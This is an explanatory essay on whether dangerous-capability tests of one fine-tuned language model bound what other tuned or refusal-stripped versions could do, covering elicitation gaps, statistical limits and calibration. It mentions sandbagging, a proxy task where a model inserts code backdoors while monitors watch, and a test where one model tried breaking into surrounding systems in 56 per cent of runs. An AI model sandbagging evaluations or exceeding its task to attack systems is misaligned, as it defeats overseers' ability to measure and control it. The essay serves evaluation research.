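# Whether capability tests on one fine-tuned model bound what other tuned versions can do

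## Fine-tuned versions and dangerous-capability tests

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of general text. The result is the base model, which can continue a text but has little tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. In fine-tuning, they train the base model further on a smaller, targeted set of examples or rewards. Any model produced by fine-tuning a base model is a tuned version of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on tuned versions.

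Developers of the most capable models also test them before release for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. They run each test on one tuned version of a model, or at most a handful. Other versions of the same base model may already exist, and more may follow. The developer keeps training the model, customers can sometimes fine-tune it through a service, and anyone with the hardware can make their own version if the developer has published the weights.

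### How one base model becomes many

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the responses the trainer wants, which raises the probability that the model assigns to those responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses. The model generates its own, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning can therefore train a model to produce better responses than anyone could write as a demonstration, provided the model generates good responses often enough for the grader to reward them.

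Either method can change every weight in the model, which is expensive. A low-rank adapter is a cheaper route: the trainer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the tuned matrix is

*W′ = W + BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is a small number. With *d* and *k* both at 4,096 and *r* at 8, *W* holds about 16.8 million weights and the adapter 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Adapters are small files. People can train dozens of them for one base model and swap them in and out, and each combination is a tuned version in its own right.

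Much fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behavior more than its skill. In refusal training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. They often also keep a helpful-only version for internal testing, which does not refuse harmful requests, and they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at single points in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions both "snapshots" from various stages of training and a helpful-only version without safeguards. People outside the companies create further versions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use open models, traces how models are derived from one another through fine-tuning, merging (combining several models) and compression (shrinking a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware).

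Product names are not a reliable guide to whether two systems have the same weights. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with more permissive safeguards on Mythos. Developers also sometimes update a model's weights without changing its name.

Risk depends on the reachable versions, meaning all the tuned versions that a specified actor could produce with specified amounts of data, compute and skill. Someone who can only prompt a closed model cannot produce any. A customer with access to a fine-tuning service can produce some, a person who holds the weights can produce many more, and the developer, with its own data and compute, can probably produce the most.

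### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do tasks that would enable severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm, which depends on who is using the model and what they already have. A state laboratory and a novice gain different things from the same answer. Evaluators cannot let a model attack a power grid or culture a pathogen to see whether it succeeds, so they rely on proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous one.

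In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, a cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. A model meets the Critical threshold if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

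OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. From this evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It decided to release the model anyway, with stronger safeguards, and to open the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers.

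OpenAI defines the "Critical" threshold in words rather than as a benchmark percentage, and people at the company judge whether each model's scores are enough evidence that it meets that description. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company put both of those later models at Critical for cybersecurity, but only GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement.

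Anthropic's July 2026 biology tests for Claude Opus 5 are more quantitative, but the company still relies on judgement to reach its conclusion. It uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy known chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic also names a score it considers notable for each test.

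| Test | Notable score | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks (CB-1) | above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images (CB-1) | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 |
| Designing DNA that evades the screening of orders (CB-1) | all 10 pathogens on at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences (CB-2) | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | exceeded |
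| Predicting whether a harmless virus shell will assemble (CB-2) | a specialised protein model's result | exceeded |

The last two tasks are proxies. The virus is one that gene therapists use to deliver DNA, and Anthropic says success on either task is necessary but not sufficient for the ability it is worried about.

Anthropic found it hard to determine with full confidence whether Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities, but treated the model as having them and applied the matching protections. It decided that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2, although the model had passed the notable score on both CB-2 tests and roughly equalled Claude Mythos 5, the company's stronger model. Additional evidence came from a small trial in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 ran twice: one run produced 17 unranked designs after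 dropping part of the goal, and the other produced nothing. Anthropic attributes this to a habit of exhaustive self-checking, which used up the time.

That trial shows how much a verdict can depend on the version tested. Two of its three runs used an early snapshot of Opus 5, not the weights Anthropic released. The problems came more from how the model worked than from a lack of knowledge, and fine-tuning often changes how a model works. Applying the verdict to a differently tuned Opus 5 would require knowing whether a little more training would have fixed those problems, which is unknown. It is also hard for outsiders to tell where the CB-2 threshold lies. When Anthropic again found that it had not been crossed, this time by Mythos 5.2, thezvi agreed but still asked what higher number would have crossed it.

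### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, capability limits the help a model could give, while its guardrails and disposition determine the help it actually gives.

A more capable model can also refuse more often. Astra is better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5 per cent of requests in attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59 per cent for Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted tempting targets around very hard tasks to see whether a model would break into the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Sol tried in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Anyone who used refusal rates to measure danger would wrongly rank Sol as the more capable attacker.

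Refusals also lower capability scores directly, because a model earns no marks for a question it declines. SecureBio, an organisation that builds biology tests for AI models, found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the items in two of its datasets, yet scored higher than a newer pre-release checkpoint on the items they answered. SecureBio therefore reports scores corrected for refusals. The correction is reasonable, but it requires an assumption about the unanswered questions, which may well be harder or more dangerous than the rest.

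A helpful-only version avoids much of this problem. Anthropic used a helpful-only Opus 5 to test for covert influence campaigns, and it fell well short of being able to run one by itself. The fully trained model refused, so a score of zero from it would have given little information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports a higher result on the same test, again using a helpful-only variant. In biology, Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 5 together with the helpful-only version, and published the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's "capability ceiling". This is more careful than testing the release version alone, but the maximum covers only versions that Anthropic had made for its own purposes, and none of the biology results comes from a version trained to do as well as possible on the dangerous task.

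### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

Even when a model doesn't refuse, its score depends on how the evaluator asks. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance on a task, by prompting, tools, sampling or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the best score obtainable from the same model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines two related terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the ability themselves. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional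 translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

A good test result shows that a model has a capability, but a poor result doesn't show that the capability is absent, because another reasonable prompt might have elicited it. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that this makes absence difficult to show. They describe a capability as hidden from a developer or auditor who doesn't know the prompt that elicits it. It may stay hidden because of clumsy prompting or because of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test.

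They add that possession, in their sense, covers what someone could exploit through prompts or what a misaligned model could use by itself. It does not cover capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit, which are available to users who have the weights or fine-tuning access. So a developer could, in principle, search every reasonable prompt, find nothing, and correctly conclude that the tested version does not possess the capability, yet still not know what brief further training would produce. The definition therefore suits closed models that outsiders can only prompt, but is a poor fit for models whose weights are public.

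### How many altered versions there are

Many models have public weights, and people alter them. Most counts of altered models cover only those changed to remove their refusals. In a Financial Times report of May 2026, which also ran as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the maker of one software tool said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), from the same month, counts over 6,000 models of one altered type on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, up from about 600 in 2024.

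The largest figure comes from the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism. In late September 2026, it found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026). This overcounts distinct models because the same weights often appear in several formats, and an advertisement doesn't prove that a model lacks safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted over 11,000 such models in August 2025 by tracing models related to a small set of known examples. These numbers count different things, so they can't be combined to measure growth. Only Michigan Public's two figures are comparable with each other, and they show a tenfold rise in about two years.

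How much danger the altered models add is a separate question. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether a person could act on it, and apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists were using the models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that such a model is not automatically harmful; his company had used open models to investigate a break-in after closed ones refused to help. Removing refusals primarily changes a model's propensity to help, and experiments are needed to determine how much it also changes capability scores. The counts do show that untested versions are common. Altered versions of popular models appear less than three days after release, according to Tech Against Terrorism. Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo rigorous internal safety evaluations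 before launch, and a person close to Meta said that Meta assesses its models' capabilities before releasing them. Those assessments take place before other people make thousands of altered versions.

If the tested version scores low, what follows for the rest?

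## What an upper bound would have to mean

To answer that, fix a base model and a budget of data, compute and skill. Each reachable version *v* has a true score *s(v)* on a given test: the share of tasks it would solve if someone prompted it and equipped it with tools as well as possible, without changing its weights. The highest of these scores is

*M = max s(v)*, over all reachable versions *v*

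and an upper bound for that base model and budget is any number that *M* does not exceed.

An evaluator has one tested version, *t*, and obtains a measured score *m*. Clumsy prompts and missing tools make *m* lower than *s(t)*. Luck or leaked answers can also make it higher, but leave those aside. If *t* is itself reachable, then *s(t)* is one of the scores over which *M* is the maximum, so

*m ≤ s(t) ≤ M*

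By itself, the measured score is a lower bound. A result of 20 per cent shows that at least one reachable version can do 20 per cent of the tasks, but another version could still be able to do 90 per cent.

Whether *t* is reachable matters here. Anyone who holds the weights of *t* can reach it with no further training. But if *t* is a version that a developer spent months training on private data and never released, an outsider who starts from the base model might be unable to match it, and *s(t)* could then lie above *M* for the outsider's budget. Evaluators can use this by testing a version stronger than any that attackers could make. They would still have to show that it is stronger at the dangerous task in question, which general skill and a lack of refusals don't guarantee.

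With a reachable version, the evaluator can turn *m* into an upper bound only by adding a safety margin and justifying its size. The margin has to cover

*M − m = [s(t) − m] + [M − s(t)]*

where *s(t) − m* is what better prompting and tools would get from the tested weights, and *M − s(t)* is what different weights would add. Suppose a developer regards 50 per cent on some test as dangerous, and its tested version scores 20. Better tools might add 15 points and better tuning another 20. Neither would cross the threshold alone, but together they take the model to 55. A developer who checks them separately, and finds each smaller than the 30-point margin, has not shown that the model is safe.

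### Limits on a score, on users and on versions

People also use "upper bound" for weaker claims, the weakest of which is purely statistical. If the tested version fails all *n* attempts at a task, its success rate may still be above zero. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death or complication. For such cases, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula it credits to Hanley, which puts the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval at 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

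The formula estimates the highest success rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would not be surprising. If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A model that fails 100 attempts out of 100 may still have a success rate of up to 3 per cent. For small samples it is better to solve the equation exactly. In the protein-design trial described earlier, Opus 5 ran only twice. If both runs count as failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is 78 per cent.

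The limit applies to a single attempt, and attackers can often make many. At a success rate of 3 per cent, someone who tries 100 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who saw no success in 100 attempts therefore cannot rule out that an attacker who also made 100 attempts would probably succeed. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success and how much time and effort each failure wastes. A failed attempt wastes little when the attacker is looking for a bug in a program on their own computer, but much more when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

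A larger sample can't make up for poor methods of detection. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine medical studies, gives the same 3/*n* rule but tells reviewers to ask first how thorough those methods were. A trial in which nobody examines the patients' livers will find no liver damage, however many patients take part. Elicitation has the same role in AI testing as those examinations have in a trial. The interval describes what would happen if the evaluator repeated the test with the same weights, prompt and tools on more tasks of the same sort. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept predictions of this kind. If a model answers 60 per cent of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, it should do about as well on other questions from that set, but they point out that real attacks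 don't come from a standard set.

A bound on what users can get from the tested version is a stronger claim, because users can change the prompt and the tools. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the benchmark's buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, meaning the tools and control software around a model. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71 per cent with one attempt at each, and all of them with several attempts. A confidence interval around the original 5 per cent could have been correct for the original set-up without bounding what users could get from the model.

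A bound over reachable versions has to cover all of this and retraining too. If a model is closed and has no fine-tuning service, the developer only needs to bound what users can get from the released version, unless somebody steals the weights. Once the weights are public, the bound must also cover retrained versions. The same test scores can therefore support a safety claim about a closed model but not about an open-weight one.

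### Standing in for the attacker

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound, a number at least as high as the score particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer first chooses the measure, such as how many backdoors (hidden ways into a program) a model would insert into company code each month. It then builds a proxy task, such as programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while monitors look for them. A red team, which plays the attacker, elicits the strongest attacks it can from the model. Finally, the developer extrapolates from the proxy to a cautious estimate for the real deployment. A benchmark score alone doesn't meet this definition, because it comes without an argument connecting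 the score to the risk.

The essay distinguishes two kinds of elicitation by whose behaviour the developer is trying to bound. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a hostile person could achieve by using or modifying the model, including by fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model itself might do if deployment inputs bring out dangerous behaviour that the test did not. The obvious example is a model that sandbags during the test and uses its full ability afterwards. The techniques overlap, and in both cases the developer substitutes a "bounding adversary" that must be at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces.

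Other people's tuned versions are mainly a problem for human-bounding elicitation, because people do the tuning. Redwood Research considers this the conceptually simpler case, at least while the deployment stays the same. The developer compares the labour and skill of its red team with those of the likely attackers. The essay's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model. If that red team can't get dangerous performance out of the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

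Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities at all, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited the best a model can do. Further training, new scaffolding or an unforeseen way of using the model could always let it succeed at a task it had failed. Their position is closer to Redwood's definition than it sounds, because they are writing about everything a system could ever do. They allow that for misuse by humans, only the abilities that humans can elicit count, and that an evaluation could in principle assess this risk if the evaluators were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses.

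They doubt that evaluators meet this condition now. An evaluator can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune for the dangerous task. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, evaluators lose essentially all of these advantages. Barnett and Thiergart also distinguish amateurs, whom evaluators can probably outperform, from states, whose abilities are secret and hard to estimate. Any claim of an upper bound therefore has to specify which attackers it covers. The results from the red team of 100 contractors may justify a claim about lone-wolf terrorists but give the developer very little information about what a foreign intelligence service could do.

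An upper bound can also become outdated. Methods of fine-tuning and scaffolding improve, so a published model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. Redwood Research calls a deployment stationary if the models and their environment stay fixed, and evolving if they don't. According to the essay, a developer probably can't produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer can try to forecast improvements, or treat the deployment as a series of short stationary periods and repeat the evaluation as methods advance. The red team can also read newly published research, which helps it keep pace with weak attackers.

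Repeated testing works well for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can restrict access after a bad result. A developer that has published the weights can still retest and learn that the old bound has failed, but it can't recall the copies. *M* therefore needs a date as well as a budget, and a developer that publishes weights needs a margin large enough to cover methods that don't exist yet.

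### The inference in four premises

Evaluators who fine-tune a model before testing it have usually claimed something more modest than a bound on *M*. In 2024, the best practice was roughly this:

1. Choose a reasonable format in which to present the task to the model.
2. Collect high-quality examples of the task and write them in that format.
3. Fine-tune the model on the examples and measure its performance.
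4. Assume that fine-tuning with other reasonable formats would give models of about the same quality.
5. Conclude that probably nobody else can get much better performance from the same model for much less money.

Step 4, which usually goes unstated, is a regularity assumption: small changes in the procedure should make only small changes in the result. This is plausible because the model may have learned nearly all of the task in pre-training, so that fine-tuning only has to connect a new kind of prompt to abilities the model already has. Any competent attempt would make that connection quickly. Further progress would require teaching the model to do the task better than it ever could, which is much harder, so different evaluators should all stop at about the same level. This reasoning may be wrong even for simple tasks. In a chess experiment, discussed further under over-parameterisation,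 two formats for the same games led to clearly different results after fine-tuning.

The conclusion in step 5 is also narrower than a developer might want, because it covers only people who spend much less than the evaluator did. It doesn't cover someone with an equal budget, or someone who waits two years for the same work to become cheaper.

For a claim about all reachable versions, the inference needs four premises:

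1. After elicitation, the score is close to the tested version's ability.
2. Differently tuned versions reach about the same ceiling.
3. Tuning within the budget adds little new ability.
4. Nobody else will tune better than the evaluator did, now or later.

If all four are true, no reachable version will score much higher than the tested one. Premise 1 keeps *s(t) − m* small. Premises 2 and 3 together keep *M − s(t)* small, but they can fail separately. Suppose a base model learned to read Portuguese well, but a version tuned for English customer service handles it badly whatever the prompt. Different tuning might restore the ability without teaching the model anything new, in which case premise 2 would be false. If a third party instead trained the model on a language missing from its pre-training data, any improvement would be new ability and would count against premise 3.

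Premise 4 is needed because evaluators support premises 2 and 3 with only the handful of methods they have tried. If they had shown that no way of tuning can add much, it would make no difference who does the tuning. Premise 4 extends the result to methods that other people know or will invent, and no experiment the evaluator runs today can establish it directly.

The words "close", "about" and "little" each allow some error, and the safety margin has to cover the combined error. If a model is far below a threshold, the premises can be quite imprecise. A small model that scores 2 per cent on a test where danger begins at 80 is probably safe to publish even if every premise is off by 10 points. Near a threshold, the premises have to be almost exact. Claude Opus 5 had already passed Anthropic's notable score on both of the CB-2 biology tests, so those tests left no margin, and the case that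 the model was below CB-2 had to rest on other evidence.

### The best of many tuners

Premise 4 is hardest to defend when many people tune the same model. Suppose *n* teams do so independently, with equal skill, and their results follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected score of the best team is *μ + σeₙ*, where

*eₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx*

Here *φ(x)* is the standard normal density, and *Φ(x)* is the probability of a value below *x*. The integrand describes one team scoring *x* while the other *n* − 1 score less, and the factor *n* is there because any team could be the best.

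*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest of *n* results. Half that distance is *eₙ*, because the normal distribution is symmetric, so *eₙ* is 1.54 for 10 teams and 2.51 for 100. For more teams, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for 1,000 teams and about 4.9 for a million.

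The table extends the earlier example, in which the danger threshold is 50 per cent. It gives the expected best score if the evaluator's score of 20 is also the average for all teams. In the last column, the teams' results have a correlation of 0.5.

| Teams | SDs above the mean | SD of 5 points | SD of 10 points | SD of 10 points, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
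| 100 | 2.51 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 37.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 36.2 | 52.4 | 42.9 |

The number of teams matters less than the spread between them. The essayist Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, gives √(2 ln *n*) as a simple ceiling on the expected best, and this grows very slowly with the number of teams. Doubling the standard deviation, however, doubles the margin that the developer needs, whatever the number of teams. An evaluator who has fine-tuned a model only once knows nothing about the spread. Several runs with different data, formats and settings would give a rough estimate, although it would reflect only the variety that one evaluator thought of.

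Greater skill helps the evaluator but doesn't remove the problem. An evaluator two standard deviations better than the average team should still expect the best of 1,000 teams to finish about 1.2 standard deviations ahead. If the evaluator is only as good as the other teams, its single result has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the highest, for any continuous distribution of results. Ten independent runs raise the chance to about 1 per cent.

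Even the highest scorer may not be the most dangerous version, because the score comes from proxy tasks. Gwern notes that when two normally distributed quantities are imperfectly correlated, the chance that the same item ranks first on both falls towards 1/*n* as the number of items, *n*, grows. The version that does best on the proxy is probably well above average at the real task, but among thousands of versions, another is likely to be better at it.

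Real teams don't work independently. They read the same papers, download the same datasets and use the same software. More than 3,500 altered models made with a single tool are certainly not 3,500 separate attempts to find the best way of tuning, and most of their makers wanted fewer refusals, not more skill. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive results for equally correlated values from those for independent ones. Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009), in *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*, do this for the maximum by splitting each value, measured in standard deviations from the mean, into two parts:

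*Xᵢ = Y + √(1 − ρ) Uᵢ*

All the teams share *Y*, whose variance *ρ* is the correlation between any two teams. *Uᵢ* is team *i*'s own independent part. Because *Y* averages zero, correlation multiplies the best team's expected lead by √(1 − *ρ*). For 1,000 teams, the expected lead falls from 3.24 to 2.29 when *ρ* is 0.5, and to about 1 when *ρ* is 0.9.

This is only partly reassuring, because a high *Y* raises every team's result at once and so makes the best result harder to predict. For a margin that holds 95 times in 100, rather than just on average, a developer needs about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean if 1,000 teams are independent, and about 3.5 if *ρ* is 0.5. The developer gains more if the evaluator also shares *Y*, for example because everyone uses the same published method. *Y* then cancels out of the difference between the evaluator's score and the other teams' scores.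 It does not cancel if a better method appears the year after the evaluator tested the model.

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, and results could follow a distribution with a longer upper tail. If they followed an exponential distribution, the expected best of 1,000 would be 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, about twice the normal figure. With still heavier tails, the best result can grow as a power of the number of teams. A test score can't exceed 100 per cent however many teams try, but that limit doesn't help when the danger threshold is 50. Gwern explains that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three limiting distributions. The normal and the exponential share one of these, so an evaluator who knew the limiting type still wouldn't know how large the margin should be.

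For fine-tuning, the most worrying departure from normality may be a rare discovery. Suppose 99 teams in 100 follow the standard recipe and score around 20, while 1 in 100 finds a much better method and scores around 60. Ten teams would have a 90 per cent chance of all missing the better method, and their scores would then look like a narrow normal distribution well below the threshold. Among 1,000 teams, at least one would almost certainly find it. The reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule applies here to teams instead of tasks. If ten independent teams all miss the better method, the share of teams that would find it could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

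## Miscalibration after fine-tuning

Premise 1, that the score after elicitation is close to the tested version's ability, can be false even if the model isn't sandbagging and the developer is honest. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and most tests record only the answer it gives. If the correct answer drops from most likely to second most likely, the score falls, although the model may distinguish good answers from bad ones almost as well as before.

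A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it assigns 70 per cent, 70 per cent should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by the model's confidence and computes

*ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|*

where *|Bₘ|* is the number of answers in bin *m*, *acc* is the share of them that are correct, and *conf* is the model's average confidence in them. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers at 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right. The first bin is off by 15 points and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

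Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that is always 70 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated even though its confidence does not help identify its mistakes. They also warn that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the evaluator groups confidence scores into bins, and that the confidence a model states in words can differ from the probabilities it computes.

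An evaluator can also be overconfident about a score, which is a separate problem from the model being miscalibrated. Someone who thought GPT-4 Turbo could score at most 5 per cent on buffer overflows would have been wrong because the model was tested with poor tools, regardless of how well calibrated it was.

### An ability behind an offset

The clearest case of miscalibration lowering a score comes from image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (NeurIPS 2024), Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues took classifiers that already recognised many classes of object and fine-tuned them on a new style of image, such as sketches instead of photographs, using only about half the classes. On two datasets of drawings and other artwork, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, average accuracy rose from 23.5 to 81.3 per cent on the included classes but fell from 23.8 to 3.5 per cent on the absent ones,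 as if the models had forgotten them.

These classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into one logit per class. Logits are raw scores, which the model converts into probabilities by the rule

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)*

where *zᵢ* is the logit of class *i* and the sum runs over all classes. To test the features alone, Mai and colleagues averaged the features of some held-out images in each class, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. By this method, accuracy on the absent classes went up after fine-tuning, from 32.5 to 50.5 per cent. The complete model could still tell the absent classes apart too, if the researchers let it choose only among them. For an absent class *c* and an image *x*,

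*p(c | x) = p(absent | x) × p(c | absent, x)*

and the damage was all in the first factor. The logits of the included classes had grown so large relative to the others that an included class nearly always won.

Mai and colleagues corrected this without retraining by adding one constant to the logits of the absent classes. They tried two ways of setting the constant from the tuning data. One used the average gap between the logits of the included and absent classes. The other treated some of the included classes as absent and looked for a constant that balanced the two groups. For comparison, they also chose a constant using the test data, which a real user could not do.

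| Accuracy on absent classes (%) | ImageNet-R and -S | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.8 | 57.4 | 65.5 |
| After fine-tuning on some classes | 3.5 | 39.1 | 22.4 |
| With constant from average gap | 30.5 | 48.2 | 44.9 |
| With constant from pretend-absent classes | 54.0 | 67.8 | 63.1 |
| With constant chosen on test data | 47.6 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
| After fine-tuning on all classes | 69.8 | 81.3 | 82.9 |

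The ImageNet column shows both parts of the margin from the previous section. An evaluator who tested the tuned model as it stood would measure 3.5. The same weights can reach at least 54.0 with a constant added, and a differently tuned version reaches 69.8. Finding the constant would have closed most of the gap, but the remaining 16 points required different tuning.

The constant shifts predictions toward absent classes, so it can mislabel images that belong to included ones. The setting that gave 54.0 also cut accuracy on the included classes from 81.3 to 60.1. An attacker who wants one dangerous ability wouldn't mind that loss, so an evaluator should be willing to accept it too.

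A single constant works because the tuning data contained no images of the absent classes. Training pushed the final-layer weights for these classes in nearly the same direction, so their logits fell together and stayed in the same order. The result was robust when Mai and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, a simple method of adjusting weights. But with Adam and similar methods, which most developers of language models use, it held only at low enough learning rates, and badly chosen settings ruined the model. The gains were also smaller when the tuning classes were few or closely related.

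### The same effect with four options

Suppose a language model answers a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C. A developer then fine-tunes it on data where the answer is always A or B, and this adds 2 to the logits of both.

| Option | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 21% | 3.0 | 49% |
| B | 0.5 | 13% | 2.5 | 30% |
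| C (correct) | 2.0 | 57% | 2.0 | 18% |
| D | 0.2 | 9% | 0.2 | 3% |

The model now answers A and gets no mark. Subtracting 2 from the logits of A and B restores the original probabilities exactly, making C the most likely answer again.

Many other distortions wouldn't have changed the answer. Adding 2 to all four logits doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying all four by 3 makes the model much more confident but leaves the options in the same order. The top answer changes only when some options shift relative to others, so a model can have a very high ECE and still get a score that reflects its capability.

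The example depends on having a fixed list of options. A model writes a program or a laboratory plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are too many possible answers to list. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) shows that making a model more likely to give an answer with a particular meaning requires adjusting the probability of each next token. The size of each adjustment depends on how likely that answer still is, given the text so far, so no single offset works for a long answer.

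### Language models before and after tuning

The standard early evidence on language models is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which documented how reinforcement learning from human preferences affected the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that tuning damages calibration even when accuracy improves. They also checked nine newer reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models.

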